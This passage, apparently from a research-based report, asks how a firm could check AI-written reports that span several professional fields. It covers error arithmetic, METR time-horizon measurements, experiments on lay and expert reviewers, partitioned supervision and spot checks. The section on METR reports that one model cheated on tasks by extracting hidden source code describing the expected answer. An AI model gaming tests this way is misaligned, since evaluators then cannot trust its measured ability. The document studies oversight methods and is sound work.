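The true figure depends on how the errors correlate. In 100 such reports, each of the five fields would have five wrong parts, or 25 in total. If no two wrong parts fall in the same report, 25 reports contain an error and 75 are sound. If the wrong parts all fall in the same five reports, 95 are sound. The share of sound reports can therefore range from 75% to 95%, and independent errors put it close to the bottom of that range.

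| Each part is right | All five right, errors never coincide | All five right, errors independent | All five right, errors always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 59% | 90% |
| 95% | 75% | 77% | 95% |
| 99% | 95% | 95% | 99% |

For 95% of reports to be entirely right, five independent parts must each be right about 99% of the time (the fifth root of 0.95 is 0.9898). At 99%, the correlation between errors hardly matters, because even in the worst case 95% of reports are sound. So a firm that doesn't know how its system's errors correlate could require 99% in every field. Proving that a system meets this standard is difficult, because it would take about 300 test tasks per field without a single failure to be 95% confident of it.

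Success rates this high are a long way off for some work. If an AI research project at OpenAI needed an agent to launch a training run, monitor it and then write the code for running the model, the rates above would give the agent a 7% chance of doing all three without help, assuming success on each step is independent of the others. Even if failures were perfectly correlated, the chance would be at most 25%, the rate for the hardest step.

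### Errors that belong to no single field

The five parts of a report can each pass their own specialist's inspection and still contradict one another. The arithmetic so far doesn't account for this, because it counts a report as right if its five parts are right.

Suppose the pump maker has spent heavily on developing its next pump. International accounting standards let a company record such spending as an asset only under certain conditions, including that the product can be completed and will probably bring in money. The accounting part of the report accepts the company's treatment of the spending as an asset, on the assumption that the regulator will approve the pump. The regulatory part says approval is doubtful without another trial. If an accountant and a regulatory specialist each review only the part in their own field, the accountant will find the treatment correct given the assumption,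 and the specialist will find no error. But the two parts cannot both be right, and the firm may pay for an asset that should not be on the books.

A reader can find this error without knowing whether the regulator will approve the pump, because the report contains two incompatible answers to that question. But they have to read both parts and understand that the accounting treatment depends on approval, which may not be explicit in the accounts.

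Fields can also use the same word differently. To a statistician, a "significant" reduction in low-blood-sugar episodes is one that chance would rarely produce. To a regulator, a "significant" change to a device is one that could affect safety or effectiveness and may need new approval. If a system used the statistical sense in the regulatory part, the sentence would still look normal. Some questions also belong to a field that nobody thought to include. If the pump has a wireless connection, its security against hackers might fall outside all five parts.

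A rough calculation shows how much agreement between fields can matter. Five fields form ten pairs. If the system makes each pair agree 98% of the time, independently, a report with five individually flawless parts will be free of contradictions only 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). If each part is right 95% of the time as well, only 63% of reports will be entirely right. The calculation exaggerates the problem, because some pairs of fields in a real report have almost nothing to do with each other. But the number of pairs grows faster than the number of fields, and a report covering ten fields would have 45 pairs.

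Specialists could test how well a system combines fields by grading each part of its work separately, then reading the parts together and counting the contradictions that remain. None of the professional benchmarks described earlier includes such a count. The main reason to want one system instead of five is that it could combine fields well, so this is the assumption with the least direct evidence.

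### Does skill in one field produce false confidence in the next?

Mars (2026) argues in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* that expertise itself makes errors between fields more likely. Mars uses the term *transitive expert error* for cases where experts apply reasoning that is valid in their own field to a problem that looks similar but works differently, and distinguishes it from ordinary overconfidence because it requires real skill.

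Experts learn to recognise patterns quickly and, with experience, to trust that recognition. When a problem in a neighbouring field shares vocabulary or mathematics with their own, they mistake it for a familiar one just as quickly and feel just as certain, so they have no reason to slow down. If they do think it over, they use the concepts of their own field and elaborate the same mistake. Beginners are more careful because nothing looks familiar to them. Mars therefore predicts that experts will do worse than beginners on such problems.

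In the pump report, a system with a strong grasp of engineering might treat a patient's blood sugar like the level in a tank, which the pump measures and corrects. It could then overlook that a patient who trusts the pump may start to check her blood sugar less often or eat differently.

Mars's main example is the 2008 financial crisis. Physicists and mathematicians had brought models from their own fields into finance, where traders change the market by using the models. The example is plausible, but one historical case can't establish the prediction. The crisis had many other causes, and there was no comparison group of beginners who priced the same securities and did better.

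The claim about AI is weaker still. Many large models use a *mixture of experts*, in which a router sends each piece of the input to a few of many smaller subnetworks. Mars argues that a router may choose the wrong subnetwork because of a superficial similarity, and that the subnetwork will then produce a fluent and confident answer. For example, "How does the net handle sudden increases in load?" could go to a computing expert when the question is about a fishing net. However, these subnetworks are not experts in the usual sense. In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found no obvious division by topic in how the router in their model Mixtral assigned text. So the analogy with a physicist who wanders into finance may not fit the inside of a model at all. It fits better where a firm sends questions to separately trained systems for fields such as law and medicine.

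The argument thus relies on earlier research for its claims about people and on analogy for its claims about AI. Mars presents no new empirical results and says that the AI examples still need validation. Researchers could test for transitive expert error directly by giving a model extra training in engineering, then measuring its accuracy and stated confidence on two sets of equally hard medical questions, only one of which resembles engineering problems. It would be good evidence for the error if accuracy fell only on the set that resembles engineering problems and confidence did not fall with it.

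Until someone runs such a test, Mars's most useful point for an overseer is that a reviewer who knows only one of the two fields will have trouble telling a correct transfer of ideas from a plausible but wrong one. This is a reason to have two specialists read the accounting and regulatory parts together, even if the theory is wrong about what causes the errors.

### Staying coherent over long tasks

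Five specialists might need several weeks for the pump report. A system that does excellent work for an hour may still lose track of its assumptions over a job of that size.

The usual measure of this ability comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which the model succeeds with a given probability, such as 50% or 80%. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks and records how long they take when they succeed. It runs each AI agent six times per task, fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and reads the time horizons off that curve. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may work for less than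 two hours.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. It also found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours.

The 12-hour figure is much less useful to the committee than it seems, because a firm can't accept reports that fail half the time. The same model's horizon at 80% success was only about 70 minutes. If the curve through these two points also held at higher success rates, Opus 4.6 would reach 95% on tasks that take a person about five minutes, and 99% on tasks that take about 20 seconds. The last two figures are extrapolations and could be far off. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones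 could distort the result.

The tasks also differ from the committee's. They are self-contained tasks that software can score, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Its human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. An employee who knew the project would be faster.

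METR also doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, since many people could work on them at the same time. By that standard, the pump report would be five medium-length tasks if its parts were independent. It is one longer task because its parts depend on each other, so a last-day change to the patent date can force changes to the forecast, the price and the recommendation.

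### Why the time horizon has become hard to measure

The tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Once a model succeeds at nearly all of them, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50% is beyond the longest tasks, and there is no data to locate it.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. But it had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the others. The best model in its new table, Claude Opus 4.5, had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. Changing the task set raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and shortened the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. METR noted that the latest models already failed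 relatively few of the tasks.

On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Above that level, the chart can show that a model is very good at such tasks, but it is of little use for ranking models.

Cheating also made ability harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and handled such attempts, so METR could not treat the result as a simple measure of ability.

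METR has since widened its tests. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks chosen for their relevance to AI research, including one on reasoning about conceptual arguments. The title of its November update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), sums up the problem: *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an account by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models kept improving quickly where software can check the result, but did worse where the task required judgement. When asked to design new evaluations for AI, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much of the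 pump report is closer to this second kind of work, since software can't determine whether a patent is strong enough to keep a competitor out.

Measurements inside companies suggest that the tasks AI agents can complete in real work are much shorter than METR's tests indicate. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If success falls smoothly as tasks get longer, the agents succeed half the time on tasks of roughly two hours. On METR's tasks, models released earlier in the year had the same success rate at 12 hours or more. Naam concludes from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart is badly misleading about current capabilities and future growth.

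The data support Naam on current capabilities, though OpenAI estimated its own success rates and task lengths. But METR had given much the same warning about its tasks, which it calls "cleaner" than real work. It also found that agents' results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. The evidence on growth is more mixed. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Yet from March to October, OpenAI's success rate doubled from 23% on the two-to-four-hour tasks and nearly tripled from 13% on the longer ones.

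### Giving the same answer twice

If the committee asked a good patent attorney when the main patent expires, and asked again another day, it would expect the same answer. To test an AI system for this consistency, someone can ask it the same question several times and compare the answers. For cross-field work, it also makes sense to ask the question in the context of different fields, for example once as a question of patent law and once as part of the revenue forecast.

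When METR ran a GPT-5 agent repeatedly on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. That model is from 2025, but the pattern affects how much anyone can learn from a second run. If the agent succeeds half the time on the unpredictable third, a single run fails on half of all the tasks, and a second run succeeds on only one in six of those. If the agent instead had a 50% chance of success on every task, a second run would succeed on half of the tasks that the first run failed.

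Comparing two runs may reveal somewhat more errors than this, because two failed attempts can contradict each other. But a system that misreads the patent the same way every time will pass the test. Newer models are still far from succeeding consistently. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62.5% over five attempts. The committee needs consistency if it wants to reuse an answer later, but consistency is weak evidence that the answer is right.

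### Recognising where its knowledge ends

A specialist who reaches the edge of her field can tell the committee to ask someone else. To see whether an AI system does this, testers can mix questions it cannot answer with questions it can, and count how often it declines. Some questions should lie on the borders between fields, where Mars expects the most confident mistakes.

The best recent models still often give a wrong answer instead of admitting they don't know. At GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate of 51%, a system that lacked the answer to four of the pump report's 80 claims would admit this for about two of them and get the other two wrong, leaving two hidden errors in the report.

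Declining when unsure helps only with questions the system has noticed. Nobody asked about the pump's wireless security and the system didn't raise it, so there was no answer to withhold. To test for such gaps, evaluators need to give the system whole assignments with something important left out of the instructions, and grade whether the system brings it up.

### One general system or several specialised ones?

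The firm could avoid some of these assumptions by using a separate system for each field. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler argued that AI as a whole might develop as a growing collection of services that each perform a bounded task, instead of as one general agent. Together the services could do anything a general agent could, including developing new services. Drexler thought this would also be safer, since people can define and limit what each service does and use some systems to check others.

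A narrow system is easier for an overseer to test. The firm can learn a good deal about a system that only does patents by giving it three hundred patent tasks. A specialised system also passes its results to the next one in a form that people can inspect, so the expiry date appears in a document and not only inside a long computation. When one developer changes its model, the other four parts of the report stay the same.

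Developers have mostly favoured general models over specialised ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that one model is the best available at computer use, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work, and demonstrates it on a circuit board, a car transmission, a tax form and a legal document. Within weeks, Anthropic reported a higher score for Claude Opus 5.5 at computer use, 81.8% against Astra's 73.5%, according to Journal du Net's *Code, bureautique, recherche*, a French comparison from September 2026. But a model doesn't have to be the best in every field to be the better choice for cross-field work. It can read the clinical trial and the engineering drawings together, which gives it a chance to notice that they describe different pumps. A specialised system has no such chance if it receives only a summary of the trial.

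Specialised systems also need a person or software to decide which of them should handle each question. Mars describes two ways this can go wrong. A question may go to the wrong specialist although the right one exists, or no suitable specialist may exist and the question goes to whichever seems closest. Better sorting helps with the first problem, but the second calls for a system that can refuse the question.

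How these advantages compare depends on how often each arrangement produces parts that conflict across fields. Suppose a general system gets each of the five parts right 95% of the time and specialised systems manage 97%. If errors are independent, all five parts are right in 86% of the specialised systems' reports and 77% of the general system's. But if the specialised systems are one percentage point worse at making each of the ten pairs of fields agree, that lead nearly disappears. The better choice can therefore depend on how well each arrangement makes fields agree, which current benchmarks don't measure.

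In practice, the alternatives are less distinct than this suggests. Drexler's case for bounded tasks also applies to general models, since a firm can ask one for a single report and nothing else. A supplier's five specialised agents may also be one general model with five sets of instructions. These agents still have to hand work to each other, and they may all have the same weakness. Before paying extra for specialists, the firm should ask whether they are different models, then run both arrangements on some of its old reports, counting errors within fields separately from errors between them.

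## Can people check work that none of them fully understands?

Nobody on the investment committee will understand all of the pump report, whether it comes from one system or five, but the committee still has to decide whether to accept it. Researchers have recreated this situation in experiments where they know the right answers but the checkers don't. Lay people usually give better answers with an AI's help than without it, but they are bad at noticing when the AI is wrong. Experts do better in their own subject, though they can still miss more than half of the planted errors.

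### Sandwiching: lay people supervise, experts grade

A sandwiching experiment uses a model that is more capable than the participants but less capable than the experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without consulting the experts or anything they have written. When the participants think the work is good enough, the experts grade it. Their grades provide the ground truth that a real overseer lacks, so researchers can test whether a method of supervision works before anyone has to rely on it.

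Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022. They used answer keys in place of the experts, and participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it. One group answered questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. The other answered questions from QuALITY about stories of about 5,000 words. They had five minutes per question, which is too short to read the story.

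| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of the people with the model, weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model scored higher than either the model or the same people working alone. But the results come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each task because those two scored so well without help (84% and 89%) that they broke the study's assumption that participants know less than the model. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. An investment committee deciding whether to buy a company doesn't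 get that feedback until long after the purchase.

The participants' confidence also rose more than their accuracy. With the model's help, average confidence on the exam questions rose from 54% to 80%, while accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. The group's combined answer reached 99% confidence, the highest the scale allowed, on 84 of the 100 questions, but 19% of those answers were wrong, so a committee could not have safely treated such confidence as proof.

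Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed these data and found that people who went beyond a single exchange with the model were significantly less likely to answer the exam questions correctly. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, so this doesn't prove that the extra questioning did harm. Recchia and colleagues suggest that much of the gain could have come from a simple strategy of answering the question yourself if you know the answer and accepting the model's answer otherwise.

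A rough calculation shows how far that strategy could go. If participants knew the answers to 43% of the exam questions and guessed among four options on the rest, they would score about 57% alone, which matches their actual score. If they instead accepted the model's answer to every question they didn't know, and the model was right on 57% of those, they would score about 76%. They actually scored 75.4%. The match is partly luck, because questions that people don't know are probably harder for the model too. But the calculation shows that the team could have beaten the model without anyone judging a claim outside their own knowledge.

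Under this strategy, the accountant would correct the accounting in the pump report and accept the other four parts as they are. This is still worth doing, but the benefit shrinks as models improve, because less and less of the accountant's knowledge is missing from the model.

### When reviewers have already seen the answer

Recchia and colleagues then chose questions that lay people could rarely answer from memory, so that this strategy would be of little use. In their first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. They gave a first answer alone, questioned GPT-3.5 and then answered again, spending about seven minutes per question. When asked directly beforehand, the model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. The instructions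 included the tactics that Bowman's participants had found useful, such as asking about each option separately and restarting the conversation in between.

Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% of the time after questioning the model. They would have scored 75% by copying the model's original answers.

The model's original answer was wrong in 192 cases, each with a different participant, and participants reached the right answer in 72 of them. In 20 of those 72, the model gave the correct answer this time. In 40, participants got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. So questioning exposed roughly one in five wrong answers. This may be hard to repeat with newer models, since participants can't find contradictions if a model is consistently wrong.

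Half of the participants first read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. This made no significant difference to overall accuracy (73% with the arguments and 69% without). But those who read both arguments did better on the questions where the model was wrong, where an overseer most needs help. Recchia and colleagues found this improvement in an exploratory analysis, so it needs a study designed to test it.

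In their second study, people had far more time. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers each answered 48 questions on the same subjects, with about 20 minutes of web research per question. Before the research, they gave their own probability for each answer and then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning. They knew that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time"; GPT-4 was in fact correct 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of AI-written questions to research, meant to help them test GPT-4's answer. This half scored 73%, and the other half scored 74%. The list may have been a distraction, since experts thought only about 40% of its questions were likely to help.

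The more important result is that participants became more confident in the AI's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong. This relates to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and believe evidence that supports what one already thinks. It also happened in a later wave of the study that paid $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident in the AI's conclusion whenever they could confirm any of its supporting claims. Someone reviewing the clinical part of the pump report might confirm the number of patients, the dates and the hospitals' names, and then trust the report's interpretation of the trial, which none of those facts support.

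Another ten people answered the questions with web research but no AI. They averaged 73%, about the same as the 106 people who saw the AI's answers, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone who saw the AI's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Anyone who copied all of the AI's answers would have scored 75%. Seeing those answers seems to have pulled both weak and strong researchers towards that score, though ten people are too few to be sure.

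This suggests that a reviewer's opinion is more useful if it is formed before seeing the AI's answer. Suppose a reviewer who works alone is right on 73% of two-option questions, the AI is right on 75%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 39% of the questions, including 73% of those the AI gets wrong. Where they agree, they will be right 89% of the time. The freelancers who saw the AI's answer first were right 74% of the time and had no comparable way to tell which answers to distrust. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because some questions are hard for everyone. The larger drawback is that the reviewer has to redo the work, which a firm could probably afford only for the few claims on which the purchase depends.

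The order may matter less for people who know the subject well. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which some physicians received the AI's opinion first and others second. Both groups made better diagnoses than physicians with conventional resources. But the trial did not show that a physician and an AI together did better than the AI alone.

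### How many errors do experts catch?

The direct way to measure a reviewer is to plant errors and count how many the reviewer finds. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, did this with an AI judge that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on criteria such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts, all with university degrees and teaching experience, first scored 12 videos by themselves. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed, and could change their own scores. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points. The experts were told to verify the AI's output but didn't know it contained planted errors.

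The experts disagreed with the altered score 44% of the time across the 26 planted errors that Dong and colleagues counted as valid. They also disagreed with 10% of the correct scores. Bigger errors were easier to spot. The experts caught errors of two points 29% of the time and errors of four points 55% of the time.

The experts seldom changed their own scores afterwards. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. The low rates are partly expected, since an expert who had already given the right score had no reason to change it. But because the two rates are so close, an overseer who looks only at what reviewers changed will learn almost nothing about where the errors are. The experts' stated disagreement was far more informative, so the committee should ask for it separately.

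Suppose reviewers with these rates examined all 80 claims in the pump report, two of which are wrong. On average they would object to 0.9 wrong claims and 7.8 correct ones, so only about one objection in ten would point to a real error. They would have a 31% chance (0.56²) of missing both errors. A second, independent set of reviewers would raise the catch rate from 44% to 69%, but the two sets together would object to 19% of the correct claims.

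Here too, the reviewers' errors are probably not independent. One video's narration put the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division. All 12 experts missed the mistake when they scored the video alone, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI judge caught it. If each expert had independently had a 44% chance of catching the mistake, all 12 would have missed it only about one time in a thousand. Adding reviewers helps catch errors that others miss through inattention, but does little when none of the reviewers knows the subject.

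A firm can also use its reviewers' catch rate on planted errors to estimate how many real errors remain. If they find 44% of the planted errors in a batch of reports and also find four real ones, the batch probably had about nine real errors, five of which they missed. This only works if real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. Dong and colleagues deliberately left out planted errors that required knowledge from outside the video, so 44% may well be too high for a report on patents and clinical trials.

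Researchers in medicine have also studied how physicians respond to errors the AI makes by itself. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 questions each, first alone and then with an AI system that cites its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. With the AI's help, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

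In 48 cases, the physician started with the right answer and the AI then gave a wrong one. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these (65%). They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the cited sources supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to support it. These groups are small. The physicians also judged for themselves which citations were supportive, so some of the difference may come from errors that were more persuasive in other ways.

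It was reasonable to trust the citations, because when most of the physicians who rated a question's citations found at least one supportive, the AI was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% when they didn't. A rule that every figure in the pump report must have a source would therefore help the committee in most cases, but it would make the remaining errors more convincing. A reviewer should read the source the system supplies and also look for sources that contradict the claim. Explanations don't solve the problem either. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, even when they were shown a visual explanation of the advice.

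A trial in lung pathology found much less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists became less accurate after seeing the AI's output in only 0.6% of observations, and that only 0.2% met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. These are shares of all observations, including those where the AI was right. On the same basis, the dermatology study's figure is 23 out of 736, or 3.1%, which is still about five times the 0.6% in pathology. The lower rate in pathology could come from a good model, careful reviewers or both, because an AI that is rarely wrong gives people few chances to adopt its errors.

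An accurate model can also make its reviewers less careful. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for harmful medical advice, warns that high accuracy can increase the risk that people overlook the remaining errors. A firm that measured what share of errors its reviewers caught in last year's system should therefore measure it again after an upgrade, even if the reviewers are the same.

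There seem to be no comparable measurements for lawyers and accountants. The studies by Recchia and colleagues included many legal questions, but lay people answered them.

### Reviewers who have already done the work

Some reviewers know the question far better than an ordinary expert because they have spent months answering it themselves. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used such reviewers in the "shadow evaluations" reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and rented computing power. An author of each original paper then graded the AI's paper as a conference reviewer would.

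Both authors rejected the AI's work, with one paper getting a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agent had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but made little progress on the questions themselves. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw many of the same failures.

One question required a detector that warns when a certain type of prediction model has become less accurate on new data. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none of them worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the same problem, called this "a huge leap". Nguyen also noticed that the paper's one respectable result, a method that beat two existing detectors, came from artificial data. On real data, the method's score fell from 0.76 to 0.60 (0.5 is no better than guessing).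 Nguyen could also name the earlier papers that had already done much of the same work.

The other question was whether changing a language model's weights can control its personality traits. David Africa, an author of the original paper, objected that the agent seemed to have hand-picked the traits and that one of its measures might be circular. Both authors recognised the agent's first ideas as similar to their own early ones, so they could see where its work had got worse. Africa observed that its hypotheses became narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one.

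AI reviewers that saw only the finished paper also found many of these flaws, including the hand-picked traits, so finding them didn't require inside knowledge. The reviewers differed from the authors mainly in how much weight they gave each flaw. They listed the fatal problems among many minor ones and mostly gave a "Weak Reject", while the authors knew which problems were fatal. A committee that receives forty objections to the pump report will also need to tell which ones are serious, because a badly labelled chart and a misread patent may each take up one line.

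The evidence is limited because there were only two papers, both graders knew that an AI had written them, and the graders may have preferred their own approach to the question. Since both papers were bad, the experiment also can't show whether these graders would have recognised a good one. But ordinary expert review is not a firm standard either. Kirgis and colleagues point to tests in 2014 and 2021 in which NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been run again.

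Shadow evaluation can't be used to check new work, because it requires people who have already done that work. But a firm can test a system on its old reports and have the team that wrote them grade the results. The firm can then judge cheaper reviewers by comparing their grades with the team's. The best test would be a report on a deal that never became public, so that the system can't look up how it turned out.

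### Asking specialists what the answer is not

Yin and colleagues developed *partitioned human supervision*, which estimates an AI system's accuracy from the answers that specialists can rule out. It works on multiple-choice questions where each option falls within a different specialist's field.

Suppose the pump maker has hundreds of reports of pumps delivering too little insulin. An AI system classifies the cause of each as the battery, the software, the tubing or the way the patient used the pump. The company has four specialists, one for each area. For each report, it picks one of them at random and asks only whether the cause lies in that person's area. If the specialist says yes, the company has the right answer, which Yin and colleagues call an *ordinary label*. If the specialist says no, the company has ruled out one option, which is a *complementary label*. The company then checks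 whether the system had chosen that option.

If the specialists are reliable, they never rule out the right answer, so the system chooses a ruled-out option only when it is wrong. A wrong answer has a one-in-three chance of being the ruled-out option, because choosing the specialist at random makes each of the three wrong options equally likely to be ruled out. On average, then, the system gives three wrong answers for each time it chooses a ruled-out option. If specialists ruled out one option on each of 300 questions and the system chose that option on 20 of them, it gave about 60 wrong answers and is about 80% accurate.

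In general, with *K* options and a share *q* of rejected options that the system avoided, the estimated accuracy is

*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

Here *q* is 280/300, or 0.933, and the formula gives 3 × 0.933 − 2 = 0.80.

The easier question gives the company a less precise estimate. The standard error, which measures how much an estimate typically varies by chance, is √((*A* + *K* − 2)(1 − *A*)/*n*) for *n* rejections. With 300 rejections, that is 4.3 percentage points, compared with 2.3 points for 300 ordinary labels. To match the precision of ordinary labels, the company needs 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* times as many rejections. That factor is 3.5 in this example, so the company would need 1,050 rejections to match 300 ordinary labels.

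The company gets a more precise estimate if it also uses the cases where the specialist said yes. If it asks one random specialist about each of 1,000 reports, it can expect about 250 ordinary labels (the yes answers) and 750 rejections, and no specialist has to understand more than one part of the pump. Yin and colleagues combine the estimates from the two groups, giving more weight to the more precise one. At 80% accuracy, the combined standard error is about 1.9 points, the same as it would be with about 460 ordinary labels.

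However, the method is much more informative about the system than about any one of its answers. A collision shows that an answer is wrong, but if there is no collision, the chance that the answer is right rises only from 80% to 86% (0.80/0.933). So a committee deciding on a single report would learn little from one specialist who says the answer lies outside her field.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on questions with known answers. On a medical exam with four options per question, they estimated GPT-5-nano's accuracy at 92.7% from 300 rejections and 92.9% from 300 ordinary labels. Its accuracy on the full set was 92.7%. They also used the method's estimates to choose between automatically generated AI workflows, and the chosen workflows did better than hand-designed ones on three benchmarks.

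The method did much worse with many options. In one test, a model had to sort Japanese financial reports into 16 industries and was right only about a fifth of the time. At that accuracy, the formula requires about 70 times as many rejections as ordinary labels for the same precision. In the test, 465 rejections gave a nearly useless estimate of 11%, with a standard error of 16 points, while only 31 ordinary labels gave 19%, with a standard error of 7 points. A larger version of the test, with over 3,000 reports, cut the standard error from rejections to about 6 points, still twice that from ordinary labels.

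No specialists took part in these experiments. Yin and colleagues generated the rejections from answer keys, so every rejection was correct. Real specialists make mistakes, and the formula magnifies them. If the pump specialists wrongly rejected 5% of the faults in their own areas, the estimate for a system that is 80% accurate would drop to about 76%.

The random choice of specialist is just as important. If a manager always asked the specialist whose area was least likely to be involved, the system would almost never have chosen the rejected option, and its estimated accuracy would be close to 100% however bad it was. Yin and colleagues discuss possible extensions for biased answers, uncertain answers and overlapping fields, but their basic formula assumes that none of these occur. The formula also needs questions with a fixed set of options, and most of the pump report isn't in that form.

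### Who checks the links between fields?

Partitioned supervision assumes that the right answer falls within one specialist's area. Suppose some pumps deliver too little insulin only because a weak battery makes the software skip a dose. The battery specialist finds that the battery is low but working as designed, and the software specialist finds that the program runs correctly at normal voltage. All four specialists correctly say that their own part is not at fault.

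If the company asks only one of the four specialists, it won't notice anything strange. The system's answer is wrong whichever option it picks, but it matches the rejected option only one time in four. That makes *q* 0.75, and the formula gives an accuracy of 25%. For faults that arise between two areas, the method would therefore give a system that is always wrong an accuracy of 25% instead of zero. Asking all four specialists about a sample of the reports would reveal the problem, because four rejections mean that the right answer isn't among the options.

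The pump report has the same weakness if five specialists each approve their own part. One remedy is for each specialist to list everything their part takes from another field, then send each item to the specialist in that field. Together, they can then test links between fields that none of them could check alone. The accountant's list would include the year the patent expires and the assumption that the regulator will approve the next pump. The patent attorney can look up the year. If the regulatory specialist replies that approval is doubtful, the accountant learns that the treatment of the development costs may be wrong.

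The AI system could draft these lists, but it would probably leave out the assumptions it had already missed. The accountant should write her own list before looking at the system's, given how strongly Recchia's participants held on to an answer they had already seen.

Some links raise questions that no single field can answer. For example, if approval takes two years longer than planned, the remaining years of patent protection may not be enough to earn back the purchase price. Whether they are enough depends on the regulator, the strength of the patent and the forecast, so the specialists have to work it out together. The committee should make one person responsible for such questions, because each specialist could reasonably assume that someone else is handling them.

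That person may not need deep knowledge of any of the fields. One way lay people in Recchia's first study found the right answer was by getting the model to contradict itself, and an attentive generalist could likewise search the whole report for statements that can't both be true. But if all five parts give the same wrong patent year, they don't contradict each other, and only someone who checks the patent register will find the error.

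None of these experiments measured how often reviewers catch errors between fields. A firm could measure this by planting a wrong patent year in copies of old reports. In one set of copies, the error would appear only in the accounting part, and in a second set it would appear in every part. If the generalist catches the error in the first set but misses it in the second, the firm still needs the attorney. If the attorney and the accountant each read only their own part and both miss the error in the first set, the firm needs the generalist too.

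## How much does a spot check prove?

Even if the firm can find a specialist for each of the five fields, it may not want to pay them to check every claim. Suppose they draw five of the pump report's 80 claims at random, compare them with reliable sources and find nothing wrong. Two of the 80 claims are wrong, but a sample of five misses both 88% of the time. So the clean result should hardly change the committee's opinion of the report.

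Sampling inspection began in factories. Its classic text, Dodge and Romig's *Sampling Inspection Tables* (1944), sets out how many items to test before accepting a batch. A manufacturer can usually tolerate a few bad screws among thousands, but one wrong claim could cost the committee its investment. The committee's problem is harder because sampling is much better at showing that errors are rare than at showing that there are none.

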